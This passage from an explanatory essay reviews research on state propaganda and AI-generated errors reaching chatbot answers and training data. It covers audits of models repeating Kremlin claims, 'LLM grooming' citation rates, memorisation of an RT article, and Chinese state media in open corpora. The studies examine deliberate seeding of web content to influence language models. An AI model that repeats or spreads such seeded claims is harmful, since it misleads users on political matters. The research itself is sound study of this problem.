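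Larger audits in late 2026 suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with it. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models only on claims that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as the supposed Russian capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 percent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent.

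GDI's figure includes answers that named the Russian source or warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34 percent. When asked eight times about Volnoye, Mistral sometimes reported the capture as fact and sometimes found no evidence for it. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the better guide for someone asking about the war in general, but GDI's questions are more like questions about a minor subject such as the Port Ellery lighthouse.

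Data voids don't fully explain why AI assistants cite sources tied to hostile states. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. AI assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, where reliable sources were available. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of them, while open state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. The answers were still generally factual, so citing state media doesn't reliably indicate that an answer is false.

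Blocking known propaganda sites may not block their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of 34 answers with the list and 13 of 34 without it, but 34 answers are too few to show whether the list made a difference. One possible reason Claude still agreed with some claims is that other pages had repeated them.

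### What has reached the weights

DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not been tuned into a chatbot, to look for the effects of training rather than search. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared, so DFRLab could not use it to test whether models had learned from them.

DFRLab tested Meta's model with a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. The same method failed with Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Models may memorise a text more easily when it is repeated many times than when it appears once among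 many others, or Meta's filters may have removed the site from the training data.

Technical accidents also affect what web crawlers collect. Pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, show their text only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, and DFRLab found that it had captured the pages they checked without their text.

A model that can recite an article may still deny its claims when asked. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond testing recitation by combining searches of open corpora, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. Its companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, reports that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, closely match state-coordinated articles, about 41 times the share from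 Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers matched five-word sequences so they could count copies on other sites as well as the originals. They conclude that state-coordinated articles influence how models write about politics.

Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the memorisation test on newer models and found that they completed phrases from state media substantially more often than the 2023 and 2024 models in the original study. The material has therefore remained in newer models. However, newer models may memorise more text of every kind. The test also does not trace false claims specifically, because state media publish true statements too.

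### How much of the loop each case covers

| Case | Did AI write it? | Did it spread? | Did it enter a training corpus? | Did a model learn it in training? | Did later models keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative electron microscopy | Suspected for some papers | Shown, 22 papers | Inferred | Shown | Shown up to 2024 |
| Bixonimania | No, a researcher planted it | Shown, in a journal article | Not shown | Unclear, perhaps only search | Not shown |
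| Millipede references | Reported | Shown, the paper reappeared | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fake local newspapers | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Unclear, perhaps only search | Not shown |
| Pravda network | Most claims came from people | Shown, links from 919 sites | Shown for Common Crawl, not for a model's corpus | Not shown | Not shown |
| RT laboratory article | No sign of it | Not shown | Inferred from Common Crawl | Shown for one model | Not shown |
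| Chinese state media | No sign of it | Shown, copies in an open corpus | Shown | Shown | Shown for phrases, not for false claims |

None of these cases completes the loop, in which a model invents a claim, the claim spreads, and a later model learns it from the resulting pages. AI was involved in both producing and repeating the fake newspapers' claims, but there is no evidence that a model was retrained on them. The microscopy phrase persisted across successive models, but it originated in a scanning error and a mistranslation.

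The evidence that claims spread because they were already popular is also weaker than the third column might suggest. Copies and links show only that a claim spread. The error in the microscopy papers may have come from copying between papers, the same faulty translation, or text bought from the same supplier. No investigator measured how the balance of true and false text changed over time, so even the persistent cases do not establish lock-in as defined for Port Ellery.

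### Which errors get onto the record

These errors all had something that made them easy to find. Nobody would write "vegetative electron microscopy" or "bixonimania" by chance, so one search finds most of the copies. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that now looks for the microscopy phrase, scans 130 million articles a week, but only for phrases and patterns that somebody has already reported. Enghoff knew which papers he had written, and the propaganda audits started from sites that investigators had already identified.

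A wrong date is hard to trace this way, because a search for "1862" finds millions of unrelated pages, and a reader of the hotel's website has no reason to suspect the year. The faults in the millipede paper were obvious, but Enghoff warned that subtler inventions might escape detection. The documented cases therefore probably leave out many plausible errors about minor subjects, which the models and training experiments suggest are the most likely to last.

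It also leaves out errors that disappeared unnoticed. If the travel site's editor corrects the wrong date before the next crawl, nobody writes an article about it. Nor do developers usually announce that a filter removed a false claim or that a new model stopped repeating one. A list of known cases therefore can't show what fraction of generated errors persist. That fraction could look too low because many plausible errors go unnoticed, or too high because investigators seldom write about errors that disappeared.

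Investigating a false claim also adds accurate text about it to the web. After journalists wrote about bixonimania, the amount of accurate text about it online far outweighed the original blog posts and preprints. Few false claims about something as obscure as a harbour lighthouse will receive that much correction.
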